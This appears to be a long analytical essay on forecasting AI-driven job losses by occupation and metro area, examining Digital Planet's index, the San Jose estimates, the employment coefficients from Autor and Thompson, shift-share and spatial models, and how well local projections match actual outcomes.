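| Task | Share of work | Start | Advance of 3 | Advance of 5 | Advance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 25% | 10% | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| Check claims against records | 45% | 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| Assess photos of damage | 10% | 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 52% |
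| Meet customers in person | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All tasks** | | **3%** | **25%** | **52%** | **71%** |

Letter writing ends up mostly automated in every column. The total depends much more on checking claims, which AI has done little of so far. Meeting customers stays at zero because odds of zero remain zero when multiplied, so the method cannot predict AI taking over an activity that nobody uses it for today. Any activity with even a little recorded use will eventually approach 100%, because the curve has no lower limit for tasks that AI can only partly do.

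The usage data come from a single period, so they cannot show how fast automation will advance. The method also has no fixed conversion between units on the curve and calendar years. The "two to five years" in the headline is therefore a separate judgment about how long an advance of 5 units will take.

Digital Planet's methodology also omits the settings for the two ends of its published range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. Digital Planet attributes the range to slower and faster adoption but gives only the baseline advance of 5, so outsiders can't reproduce the range or judge how plausible its limits are.

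The third step also makes every starting level depend on the top activity. Suppose that activity is programming, and a popular new tool doubles the measured use of AI for it. Programming still starts at 25%, but every other activity starts at half its previous level, even though people use AI for it as much as before. This would lower the forecast for claims clerks, for example. A task that would have started at 1% starts at 0.5% and ends at 43% instead of 60%.

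### From automated tasks to lost jobs

To convert lost tasks into lost jobs, the researchers use a statistical relationship from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Its main idea is that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes, which Neil Thompson illustrates with taxi drivers and proofreaders.

Computers took over routine work from both bookkeepers and stock clerks, and the two occupations could have had the same score for exposure to computers. Bookkeepers mostly lost their simpler tasks, so the remaining work required more expertise and fewer people could do it. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly wage, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Stock clerks lost more of their skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept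 the counting and shelving. Their number grew from about 0.5 million to 1.5 million, and their wage fell from about $14 to $12.

Autor and Thompson estimated several versions of this relationship. The one that fits Digital Planet's description has these coefficients in the 2025 working paper:

change in log employment = 1.296 × change in tasks − 0.589 × change in expertise

The change in tasks is a fraction, so losing half of them is −0.5. Expertise is in standard deviations, a measure of how much occupations typically differ. The predicted job loss is then:

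job loss = 1 − e^(change in log employment)

If the claims clerk's remaining work requires the same expertise as before, an advance of 5 removes 52% of the tasks and 49% of the jobs. An advance of 3 removes 28% of the jobs, and an advance of 7 removes 60%. With an advance of 5, the job loss falls to 39% if the required expertise drops by 0.3 standard deviations, because more people can then do the work, and rises to 57% if the required expertise increases by the same amount.

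Finally, the researchers reduce the predicted losses in physical jobs because their activity groups can combine very different tasks. "Provide information or assistance to the public," for example, covers both writing headlines and announcing a judge's entrance to a courtroom. Without a correction, the method would predict job losses for bailiffs because chatbots are good at writing. An occupation keeps all, two-thirds, one-third or none of its predicted loss, depending on how physical it is. The correction is sensible, but its steps are large. Two almost equally physical occupations can fall on either side of a boundary, so that one keeps two-thirds of its predicted loss and the other only one-third.

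### Outside the range of the past

Tasks changed slowly in the data behind these coefficients. For example, between 1977 and 2018, a period that covers the whole spread of office computers, file clerks lost 13% of their listed tasks, including operating a keypunch. They gained 5%, including entering data into computer systems.

In Autor and Thompson's plots, the net change in tasks ranges from about −8% to +8% per decade. The plots group similar occupations, so some individual occupations may have changed more. Even so, the AI projections are much larger. According to The Fletcher School, the index projects that AI will automate 67% of historians' tasks. Losing 8% of tasks per decade for four decades would total only about 30%.

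The formula gives a rough limit on the job losses that the historical data can support. A task loss of 8%, with no change in expertise, predicts a job loss of about 10%. The plotted changes in expertise reach about 0.3 standard deviations per decade, and adding a rise of that size brings the predicted loss to 24%. The index projects losses more than twice as large for computer programmers (55%) and for writers and authors (57%). These occupations put San Jose and other technology centers at the top of the ranking, so the ranking depends on the part of the forecast that past data support least.

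This is the same problem that made quantile mapping fail in Florida, where future temperatures went beyond the historical range. The formula also gives strange results at the extreme. An occupation that loses the first 1% of its tasks loses about 1.3% of its jobs, but one that loses almost all of its tasks loses only about 73%, which leaves more than a quarter of the workers with practically nothing to do. The formula is meant for small changes and could still be right about those.

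The chosen version of the regression excludes the four occupations with the steepest falls in employment, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. These occupations nearly disappeared and are probably the closest historical parallels to the index's forecast for programmers. Including them would raise the coefficient on tasks only from 1.296 to 1.430, so the forecast would not change much. Even then, four occupations would be a weak basis for predicting large losses.

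Even within the historical range, changes in tasks and expertise are only loosely related to employment growth. Changes in tasks alone explained about 13% of the variation in growth between occupations, and changes in expertise alone about 3%. The coefficient of 1.296 has a standard error of 0.485, so values from about 0.35 to 2.25 are consistent with the data. For the claims clerks who lose 52% of their tasks, this means job losses of 16% to 69%. Digital Planet's range reflects different speeds of adoption, not this uncertainty.

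The two studies also measure different things under the same names. Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions four decades apart and counted the tasks that had disappeared or appeared. Digital Planet weights tasks by how often people do them, counts a half-automated task as half lost, and includes no new tasks to offset the losses. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity and specialization of the words in a task description, while Digital Planet uses a model based on how much preparation each occupation requires. Putting both measures on the same scale doesn't guarantee that Autor and Thompson's coefficients apply to Digital Planet's measure.

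Another difficulty is that the coefficients measure employment relative to other occupations. Suppose employment in comparable occupations grows by 15% over a decade, and claims clerks do 10% worse because they lose tasks. Employment of claims clerks is then 1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035 times its old level, a rise of 3.5%, even though the index would show a 10% loss. That is a reasonable figure for the shortfall against the jobs that would otherwise have existed, but a reader could easily take it to mean that one clerk in ten will be laid off.

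Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive." In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they apply the same ideas to AI and describe two broad scenarios. AI might make the expertise of a few people more valuable, or it might help many more people do skilled work in fields such as law, health care and software. They expect some of both.

Digital Planet's report also argues against premise 5. It warns against assuming that AI will move people into higher-value work as earlier technologies did, and stresses that AI affects professional work that earlier automation mostly spared. These are good reasons to doubt that coefficients from 1980 to 2018 will apply to AI.

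### San Jose's job losses

To estimate local job losses, Digital Planet uses the same weighted average as for its exposure map, but replaces each occupation's exposure score with its national loss rate. It therefore counts 55 lost jobs for every hundred computer programmers, whether they work in San Jose or in Enid, Oklahoma, and regardless of what their employers do with AI.

The San Jose figure therefore contains no local information about adoption, tasks or demand. It is 9.9%, compared with 6.2% nationally, because a larger share of San Jose's workers are in occupations with high loss rates. Those rates partly reflect who uses Claude, because programmers use it heavily, which gives programming tasks a high starting level.

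A faster or slower advance does more than raise or lower every place's figure by the same percentage. Suppose one town's jobs have 40% of their tasks starting at 10% and the rest at zero, while in another town every task starts at 1%:

| Share of tasks automated | Advance of 3 | Advance of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 28% | 38% |
| Second town | 17% | 60% |

The first town is more affected if AI advances slowly, and the second if it advances quickly. Real metros have much more similar job mixes than these towns, so reversals this large are unlikely, but metros that are close together in the ranking could easily change places.

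The index has many occupations that could cause such changes. The Fletcher School reports 33 "tipping point" occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose projected losses range from under 10% to over 40% depending on how quickly adoption accelerates. Because the logistic curve is steep in the middle, some occupations will almost inevitably show swings like this. A college or state agency could still watch them for early signs of the faster scenario.

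### Who could find another job

Losing a job does much more harm to some people than to others. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a study published by Brookings, leave open how many jobs AI will remove and ask who would have trouble finding new work. They rate each occupation's adaptive capacity using four things:

- workers' savings, after debts, that they can readily spend
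- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on growing ones
- how densely populated the places where they work are
- their age

Each has some support from research on earlier job losses. After the Great Recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. People with savings can also afford to search longer for a suitable job.

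The researchers then combined adaptive capacity with the 2023 exposure scores. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that are also in the least adaptable quarter. These 6.1 million are mostly office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and similar workers, and about 86% are women.

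This produces a different map from the one for job losses:

| Question | Result for San Jose | Places that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work could AI change? | 59 on Indeed's index, while most metros score 40 to 49 | San Jose, Seattle |
| What share of jobs could disappear? | 9.9%, the highest of any metro | San Jose, Washington, Durham |
| Where are exposed workers least able to adapt? | Known for exposed workers who could adapt | Laramie, Wyoming; Stillwater, Oklahoma; Springfield, Illinois |

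San Jose's position changes between measures because of its software developers. AI can do a lot of their work, and people already use it for programming, so San Jose scores high on exposure and projected job losses. But developers tend to have savings and skills that other employers want, which keeps them out of the vulnerable group. Laramie and Stillwater, which are college towns, and Springfield, a state capital, have many administrative jobs.

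University towns rank near the top of both the job-loss and the vulnerability lists, but for different reasons. Ann Arbor and Boulder rank high in the Digital Planet index, which attributes high rates like theirs to knowledge-intensive work. In Laramie, the concern is clerical staff. A retraining program for one group might be of little use to the other.

The vulnerability map is also limited because it shows only differences in local job mix. Manning and colleagues measure adaptive capacity for whole occupations, so an office clerk in Laramie has the same score as one in New York. The score includes population density, but uses a national figure for each occupation rather than local density. Across metros, the share of workers in vulnerable occupations ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, with a national average of 3.9%.

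Most of the evidence behind the measure also comes from local job losses, after which displaced workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. If one San Jose company lays off 500 developers, it helps them a lot to have hundreds of other software companies nearby. It may not help much if AI reduces hiring at all those companies at once. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the number of available jobs may then matter more than the characteristics of workers. San Jose could therefore be resilient to ordinary layoffs and still do badly if Digital Planet's projection is right.

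Arizona combines several of these ideas in an AI exposure risk model, which the director of its Office of Economic Opportunity described in June 2026 as covering occupations, wage paths and growth potential. *Arizona's workforce cannot afford to wait* (Foote, 2026) reports that training organizations already use the office's data to redesign courses, enrollment strategies and career guidance. By November, the office had an AI Displacement Exposure Index, which *Why AI adoption has professionals considering a career change* (Terry, 2026) describes as a model of which jobs are most at risk.

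The name combines exposure and displacement, and a training provider needs to know which of them a high score means. A provider might respond to high exposure by teaching AI skills within an existing course, and to likely displacement by enrolling fewer students. Foote lists what the model covers but doesn't explain how the office weighs each item or whether it has compared the results with actual job losses.

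### How far apart the national forecasts are

Estimates of national job losses differ much more than the projected rates for most metros. The national estimates range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, or 1.8% to 12.9% of the 151 million jobs in the index, a gap of 11 percentage points. San Jose, the metro with the highest projected rate, is less than 4 points above the national average. The index projects that New York will lose over 600,000 of its roughly 9 million jobs, or about 7%.

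If San Jose's losses were proportional to the national total, they would be about 3% in the low scenario and 21% in the high one. A planner there would learn more from knowing which national scenario is right than from any improvement in the local job counts.

Other forecasts disagree about as widely. Digital Planet notes that its central estimate is close to Goldman Sachs' earlier estimate of 6% to 7% (range 3% to 14%). The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on how earlier technologies affected employment, so they could share an error. Goldman Sachs' newer estimate is 9%, and Acemoglu estimates at most 2% to 4%, net of new jobs.

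Views outside economics vary even more. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the fear of job losses a "hoax." Both have an interest in how the public sees AI, so their statements are better evidence of the disagreement than of how many jobs will be lost.

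Some sectors differ enough that their order stays the same despite this uncertainty. The index projects losses of 18.3% in the information sector and 0.6% in hotels and restaurants. If each sector's losses changed in proportion to the national total, information would still lose about 5% in the low scenario, while hotels and restaurants would lose about 1% in the high one. The order of these sectors could still be wrong if the underlying occupation rates are wrong, but it doesn't depend on how fast AI advances overall. The same comparison doesn't separate San Jose from the country, because San Jose would lose 3% in the low scenario, far less than the 12.9% the country would lose in the high one.

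### The case for scenarios

Digital Planet's researchers can reasonably answer many of these objections. They describe the results as "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast," and say they want to help people prepare before the losses arrive. By the time there is good data on AI's effects, many people may already have lost their jobs. The researchers also warn that licensing rules, unions and management decisions will affect the outcome, and that losses may start slowly and then accelerate.

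A scenario can be useful without being the most likely future. A community college could ask what it would do if half of the programming jobs in its area disappeared, and find that it has no course to offer the people affected. The precise coefficient hardly matters for that purpose.

But the scenario defense is weaker for a ranking of 530 areas that gives San Jose a figure of 9.9%. The report also says "we project" and claims that policymakers can target their response very precisely. To use the results as scenarios, a local planner would need San Jose's figures at several speeds of adoption, with the settings behind each, and would have to check whether a decision makes sense at both 3% and 21%.

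## Why local effects do not add up to the national one

Digital Planet's local job-loss estimates add up to its national total because the researchers use the same loss rate for an occupation everywhere. But layoffs also affect other employers. When San Jose's software companies lay off programmers, the city's restaurants lose customers, while a hospital in Ohio may pay less for software. The sixth premise of the argument for local figures is that a forecaster can ignore these connections and treat each place separately.

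### How places affect each other

If the Hartford insurer from the earlier example uses AI to replace 500 claims clerks, the clerks eat out less and put off home repairs. Hartford's cooks and builders then lose work too, even though AI can't do their jobs. Economists call services like theirs nontradable because customers have to buy them nearby.

Trade also spreads the effects to other regions. Lower premiums leave customers in Ohio with more to spend, which can create jobs there, but a competitor in Des Moines that doesn't use AI may lose business and cut staff. If the insurer keeps its prices the same and earns more profit instead, the money goes to shareholders, most of whom probably don't live in Hartford.

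Workers can also spread the effects to other places. Clerks who move to Boston compete with clerks there for jobs, and others may apply for remote jobs at a company in Dallas. Remote work can also bring losses to places with no insurance offices. If some of the 500 clerks worked from home in a rural Vermont county, that county loses income, but a map of Hartford's jobs would not show the loss there.

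A company with several sites has to choose where to cut jobs. An insurer with equally exposed offices in Hartford, Tampa and Omaha might use AI to handle all its claims from two of them and close the third. An exposure map would show the same risk in all three cities, but all the job losses would be in one of them.

### The shift-share design

Researchers who study such effects in real data often use a shift-share design. It combines national changes in each industry, the shifts, with each industry's share of local employment:

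exposure of a place = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × national change in that industry)

Suppose the share of firms using AI rises nationally by 20 percentage points in insurance and 5 points in retail. A town with 30% of its jobs in insurance and 70% in retail has an exposure of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5. A town with 10% in insurance and 90% in retail has an exposure of 6.5.

This is nearly the same calculation as for an exposure map, with industries instead of occupations. But researchers then compare exposure with what happened to local employment, by fitting a line:

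change in local employment = *a* + *b* × exposure + other local influences

The slope *b* shows how much worse or better the more exposed places did than less exposed ones. Researchers rely on national changes in AI use rather than local ones because a booming town may hire more people and also buy more AI, which would make AI look good for jobs even if it wasn't.

### What comparing places leaves out

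AI can affect a town through the town's own exposure, *x*, and through the average exposure of the whole country, *X*, which changes prices, incomes and interest rates everywhere. In the simplest case:

change in local employment = *b* × *x* + *c* × *X*

The second term is the same for every town, so it disappears when a researcher subtracts one town from another:

difference between two towns = *b* × (*x*₁ − *x*₂)

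The fitted line therefore gives an estimate of *b*, while *c* × *X* becomes part of the constant *a*, together with recessions and anything else that affected the whole country. But the national effect includes both parts:

national effect = (*b* + *c*) × *X*

Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the intercept is another name for the constant. The same local evidence can fit a national loss or a national gain. Take two towns of equal size with exposures of 2 and 6, and a slope of −0.5:

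| Effect common to both towns | Less exposed town | More exposed town | Gap | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| +3 | +2 | 0 | −2 | +1 |

In the last row, AI creates jobs overall and neither town loses any. A researcher comparing the towns would still find that the more exposed one did 2 points worse, as in the other rows.

In a simplified model in *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025), an extra dollar of government spending in one state raises output there by a dollar compared with other states. But if spending rises nationally, the central bank raises interest rates, which reduces consumption everywhere, so national output rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar spent. If AI weakened employment and inflation, the central bank could instead cut rates and support jobs in every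 state.

The common effect can also be negative. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) describes displaced factory workers who compete for service jobs and push down service wages. A researcher who treated service workers as an unaffected comparison group would underestimate the harm.

Researchers sometimes get a national total by multiplying the local slope by the national change, which assumes that *c* is zero. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, describes this step as requiring strong assumptions and cites as an example a well-known 2013 estimate that import competition explained a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment. Digital Planet's forecast has a similar weakness because its coefficients come from comparing occupations with each other.

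### Robots: local and national effects

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated local effects and then used a model to estimate the national ones. They studied 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, when American employers added about one industrial robot per thousand workers. They used robot adoption in five European countries and each zone's mix of industries in 1970 to separate technological progress from purely American events, such as a recession in Detroit.

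| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | One zone compared with others | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | 3.3 |
| Jobs lost to 120,000 additional robots | 756,000 | 400,000 |

Adding up the local effects would nearly double the estimated national loss. The national figures are smaller because, in the model, robots make goods cheaper for people in other zones and produce profits that households across the country share. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national estimates than the local ones, because the national estimates depend on assumptions about how zones interact.

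Much of the local job loss was in work that robots don't do. In one version of the analysis, manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment, and the rest was in other parts of the local economy, including construction, shops and personal services. A forecaster who counted only the jobs that robots could take would have missed most of the loss. The 9.9% projected for San Jose also leaves out the restaurant workers and builders who depend on programmers' spending, so it could be too low even if the forecast for programmers is right.

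Local effects also change over time. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect shrank from −0.39 to −0.25 percentage points, while the wage effect grew from −0.77% to −1.13%. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and that some of the lost jobs came back.

### AI before ChatGPT

Two studies apply the same approach to earlier forms of AI in the same 722 commuting zones. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) has no direct data on local AI use, so it measures it by the growth of 19 occupations that build or run such systems. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) combines a national survey of firms' AI use with each zone's mix of industries.

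| | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 |
| Measure of AI | Jobs for data scientists, programmers and similar workers | Share of firms using five technologies, including machine learning and automated vehicles |
| Number of industries | 188 | 47 |
| Change in share of people with a job, for one standard deviation more AI | −1.0 point per decade | −0.98 points over the period |
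| Ages with clear losses | Mainly 25–44 | 16–25 and over 45 |

The estimates for total employment are almost identical, and both studies find losses in manufacturing and among less educated workers. But their results differ on age. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute almost 88% of the effect to people aged 25 to 44 and find almost none among those over 45, while Huang finds clear losses among that older group. The different study periods may explain part of this, but the two measures of AI may also capture different things.

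Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that without any AI adoption, the share of people with a job in an average zone would have grown by 0.6 percentage points more. Their method can't measure effects common to all zones, so they say this is not an estimate of what would have happened in a country without AI. They also found that about three quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labor force, so a local unemployment rate would not have included most of it.

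#### From a local loss to a national gain

Huang builds a national model that reproduces the local estimates, which imply that a zone with one more AI-using firm per thousand lost about 0.75 percentage points of employment compared with other zones. In the model, the same increase in AI use across the whole country changes employment by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, and wages by between −0.8% and +1.0%.

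The national result depends mostly on how much AI reduces the cost of the tasks it takes over. If the saving is small, firms replace workers but their prices hardly fall, so customers buy little more. A large saving lowers prices and raises incomes, which creates demand for work that AI can't do. At a saving of 27%, Huang's model gives a national gain of 0.14 points, although exposed places still do worse than others.

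That 27% is uncertain. It is the average from two experiments with generative AI, while the local data predate ChatGPT, and Huang notes that it is on the high side of published estimates. The size of the effects is also hard to believe, since one more AI-using firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45% in the model. The model describes small changes from a starting point where only one firm in 100,000 uses AI, and scaling its results up to the quarter of American firms that now use AI would give absurd growth. The model is better evidence that the national effect could be positive or negative than of its size.

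### Objections to shift-share studies

Places with a lot of AI or robots may also have lost jobs for other reasons. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) explains that researchers can defend the shift-share method by arguing that either the local industry shares or the national shifts are unrelated to those other causes. It is rare for both to be unrelated to them.

All three studies try to rule out other causes by controlling for each zone's population, industries and exposure to Chinese imports, among other things. They also test whether later exposure to AI or robots is correlated with employment changes in earlier decades, when the technology could not have caused them. It isn't, so a long-running decline in the exposed places is unlikely to explain the results. A new problem that hit the same industries in the same years still could.

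The main worry in the robot study is the car industry, whose share of employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between zones. If zones that make cars had some other problem after 1990, its effects could be mistaken for those of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated separate effects for robots in the car industry and robots elsewhere. The estimates were −0.46 and −0.37 points, a difference too small to rule out that the two effects are equal.

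Bonfiglioli and colleagues took out the industries with the fastest AI growth and still found a loss of jobs. They also calculated that a hidden influence would undermine their result only if its direct effect on employment were at least 60% as large as that of AI adoption.

Estimates of local effects can also be less certain than they appear. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, generated random changes for each industry and tested whether they affected real employment in US commuting zones. A test at the 5% level should find a false effect about 5% of the time, but the usual methods found one up to 55% of the time. Employment in zones with similar industries tends to rise and fall together, even when the zones are far apart, so the 722 zones provide much less independent evidence than 722 unrelated ones would.

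Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated their analysis with methods that allow for this, as did Bonfiglioli and colleagues, and the conclusions of both studies held. But according to *Assessing Inference Methods* (2019), such corrections work when there are many industries and none of them dominates. These conditions fit the AI study, with its 188 industries, better than the robot study, which has only 19 and in which the car industry matters so much.

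Huang's main estimates account for similarities between zones in the same state, but not between distant towns with the same industries. A margin of error only about 25% larger would make the main employment result statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

### Why language models may be different

Neither AI study covers the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The technologies in Huang's data include self-driving warehouse vehicles and machine vision. Several manufacturing industries, such as machinery and plastics, were among the heaviest users. The losses fell mainly on manufacturing, lower-skilled services and middle-skilled workers. Language models affect a different set of jobs, including many office jobs that earlier automation did not affect.

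The measure used by Bonfiglioli and colleagues might give the wrong answer today. They treat growth in programming jobs as a sign that an area is adopting AI, which made sense when firms needed programmers to build their own systems. But AI now writes much of the code, so if companies in San Jose replaced programmers with AI, the measure would show a fall in AI adoption. Their model allows for this, because the number of AI specialists in it rises with AI use at first but can fall once AI automates their work too.

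More of the effect may also be common to all places. A firm anywhere can subscribe to a chatbot, and most American metros have similar exposure scores. If language models changed employment by about the same amount everywhere, researchers could learn almost nothing about the effect by comparing more exposed places with less exposed ones, however large it was nationally.

### Spatial models and what they assume

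Economists can try to calculate how places affect each other with a spatial equilibrium model. The model is a set of equations covering many local economies, in which wages, prices and output adjust until supply equals demand everywhere. It is the closest thing economics has to a regional climate model, because it simulates local processes instead of applying a fixed rule to each place. Unlike most regional climate models, it also lets effects travel in both directions, so a change in Hartford can affect Ohio, and Ohio's response can affect Hartford.

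Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and Huang's, which builds on it, include only some of these connections:

| Connection | How the two models treat it |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | Included, with no transport costs |
| Profits | Shared among households nationwide |
| Spending on local services | Included |
| Migration | Left out, so workers stay in their zone |
| Remote work | Left out |
| Companies with several sites | Left out |

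The assumption about transport costs makes the equations much easier to solve, but it also means that goods cost the same everywhere, so a town next to an automated factory benefits no more from the factory's lower prices than a town 2,000 miles away. The models can still show that adding up local losses gives the wrong national total, but they are much less useful for working out which towns gain from automation in Hartford.

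Small differences between models can also determine whether they predict a national gain or loss of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that robots cut costs by 30% and estimate a national loss. Huang assumes a similar saving from AI, 27%, and estimates a gain. The results don't contradict each other, because the technologies and local estimates differ and Huang adds a fixed cost of adopting AI. But neither local dataset could show whether the national estimate was right about the direction of the effect.

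The robot model implied that the use of industrial robots would grow by 136%, close to the actual 139%. This supports its account of how firms adopt robots, but it doesn't test the estimate of 400,000 lost jobs.

Matthes and colleagues propose a method that relies less on a detailed economic model. It estimates the effect common to all places by combining estimates from comparing places with data on how they all move together over time. The results depend heavily on the data. The researchers learned little about the national effect of government spending from annual state figures, but found a clear national effect of stock market wealth on employment in quarterly county figures. The method would be hard to apply to language models, because there are only about four years of data and AI use has mostly risen steadily, which makes its effect difficult to separate from other trends.

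## Local projections tested against outcomes

A local projection can rest on weak premises and still turn out right, because some errors are small and others cancel. Comparing it with what happened is a more direct test than examining its premises. The case for local figures is that readers learn something from them beyond the national figure and the known facts about the place. The added-value formula from climate science can measure this as the share of a baseline's error that the local projection removes, where the baseline is a forecast anyone could have made without the projection.

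### What a projection has to beat

The simplest baseline uses the national figure everywhere. Another assumes that each place's recent trend will continue. The hardest baseline to beat is probably one that scales the national figure by one well-known fact about the place, such as its share of graduates or office workers. If 4% of office jobs disappear nationally and a metro has 1.5 times the national share of graduates, this baseline predicts that the metro will lose 6% of its office jobs.

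Suppose five metros of equal size lose an average of 4% of their office jobs over five years, and the national forecast predicts that average exactly. Graduates make up 40% of the metros' combined population.

| Metro | Graduates | Actual loss | National figure | Own past trend | Graduate rule | Exposure map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1.5% | 2% |
| B | 35% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 3.5% | 3% |
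| C | 40% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| D | 50% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| E | 60% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| **Average error, in points** | | | **1.6** | **2.0** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The map puts all five metros in the right order. Its added value is (1.6 − 0.4) / 1.6 = 0.75 over the national figure and 0.80 over the past trend, but zero over the graduate rule, which has the same average error. Averaging the map and the rule still gives an error of 0.4, so the map would not have improved the forecast of a planner who already had a table of graduate shares.

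Real exposure scores also correlate with education. In British survey data, Henseke and colleagues found that graduates rank 25 percentile points higher in exposure than workers whose highest qualification is from secondary school.

### The record of official projections

States' official job projections are also a form of downscaling, because most states rely heavily on Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) methods, according to *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix* (2023). State offices can then add what they know about local industries.

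The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) comes closest to a real test of whether local projections add value. It compares old projections from 36 states with actual job growth from 2014 to 2024 in 647 occupations. It also uses the same data to score the national projections and a forecast that simply extended each occupation's growth in the state from 2009 to 2014.

BLS also checks its national projections against a baseline in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The table includes the 2014–24 results from its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. The national errors are sums of differences in employment shares, while the state errors are average differences in growth, so only the last column can be compared across the two, and only roughly.

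| Projection | Baseline | Projection's error | Baseline's error | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, broad occupation groups | Constant job shares | 9.6 | 11.5 | 0.17 |
| National, detailed occupations | Constant job shares | 19.6 | 21.1 | 0.07 |
| State, detailed occupations | State's own past trend | 28.5 | 34.7 | 0.18 |
| State, detailed occupations | National projection | 28.5 | 28.2 | −0.01 |

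On average, the states' projections were no more accurate than the national ones, as the 0.3-point difference was not statistically significant. The state projections correlated slightly better with actual growth (0.27 compared with 0.23), so they may have been a little better at ranking occupations by growth. Past trends had almost no correlation with actual growth (0.04), perhaps because 2009–14 was a recovery from a deep recession.

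All of these errors are large compared with the average occupation's growth of 8.3%. Growth in truck driving, for example, exceeded the average state projection by more than 15 percentage points. Some of the error probably comes from the survey used to measure actual growth, since its estimates for a small occupation in one state can jump even when employment doesn't. That noise affects every method and makes real differences between them harder to detect.

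Accuracy also varied by state. The average error was below 23 points in Connecticut and Wyoming, but 37.7 in Nevada and 40.9 in Idaho. The Cleveland Fed could not explain the difference, so people in other states have little basis for judging how far to trust their own projections.

Correctly projecting whether jobs will grow or decline is a weak test of accuracy when most occupations grow. BLS got the direction right for 86% of occupational groups in 2014–24, but only 4 of the 22 broad groups shrank, so guessing "growth" every time would have been right for 82% of them. For 2008–18, BLS picked the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52% of the time. At the state level, both the national and the state projections got the direction right about 60% of the time.

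The official methods assume steady technological change. An AI map could be more accurate if AI's effect on local employment is large enough to distinguish from other influences.

### Exposure scores and unemployment before ChatGPT

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested older exposure scores on real job losses. They used monthly records of unemployment benefits from every state for 2010 to 2020, and calculated what they call unemployment risk for each broad occupation group:

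unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

Single scores explained little of the variation across occupations, states and months. The best one, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7%. Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, the source of the widely cited 47% figure, explained 0.1%. A crude baseline, the share of workers with a bachelor's degree, explained 1.8%.

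Combining a dozen scores worked much better. A model using each occupation's skills and education, the state, the year and the month explained 57.4% of the variation. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5%, reducing the squared error by about 42%.

That is the most favorable result for exposure scores so far, but it is weaker than it seems. Each score is one fixed number per occupation group, and there are only about 22 groups, so a dozen scores can capture much of each group's usual level of unemployment. Construction workers claim benefits more often than programmers in almost any year, and a forecaster could learn this from last year's claims. The researchers did not use an occupation's own past unemployment risk as a baseline. They also fitted the model to the outcomes it was explaining, and applied scores published as late as 2024 to earlier years. The gains were similar on records left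 out of the fitting, but that test did not involve forecasting a later period.

The best score also depended on the state. One set of scores based on patents worked best in California, which makes sense because it focuses on information technology. A forecaster who chose a score for its good national record could therefore have picked the wrong one for a particular state.

#### What happened to the 47%

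Frey and Osborne's forecast is hard to test because it had no deadline. They wrote of jobs that might be automatable "over some unspecified number of years." The near-zero link between their scores and unemployment up to 2020 doesn't refute the forecast, but it means the scores would have been a poor guide to where people would lose jobs in that decade.

The scores are also a poor guide to which jobs are exposed to today's AI. Their correlation with Henseke and colleagues' index of exposure to generative AI is −0.58, so the jobs that looked most at risk in 2013 tend to be the least exposed now. A state that used the scores to plan retraining would have focused on the wrong occupations for the technology that arrived ten years later.

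Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent earlier study that rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

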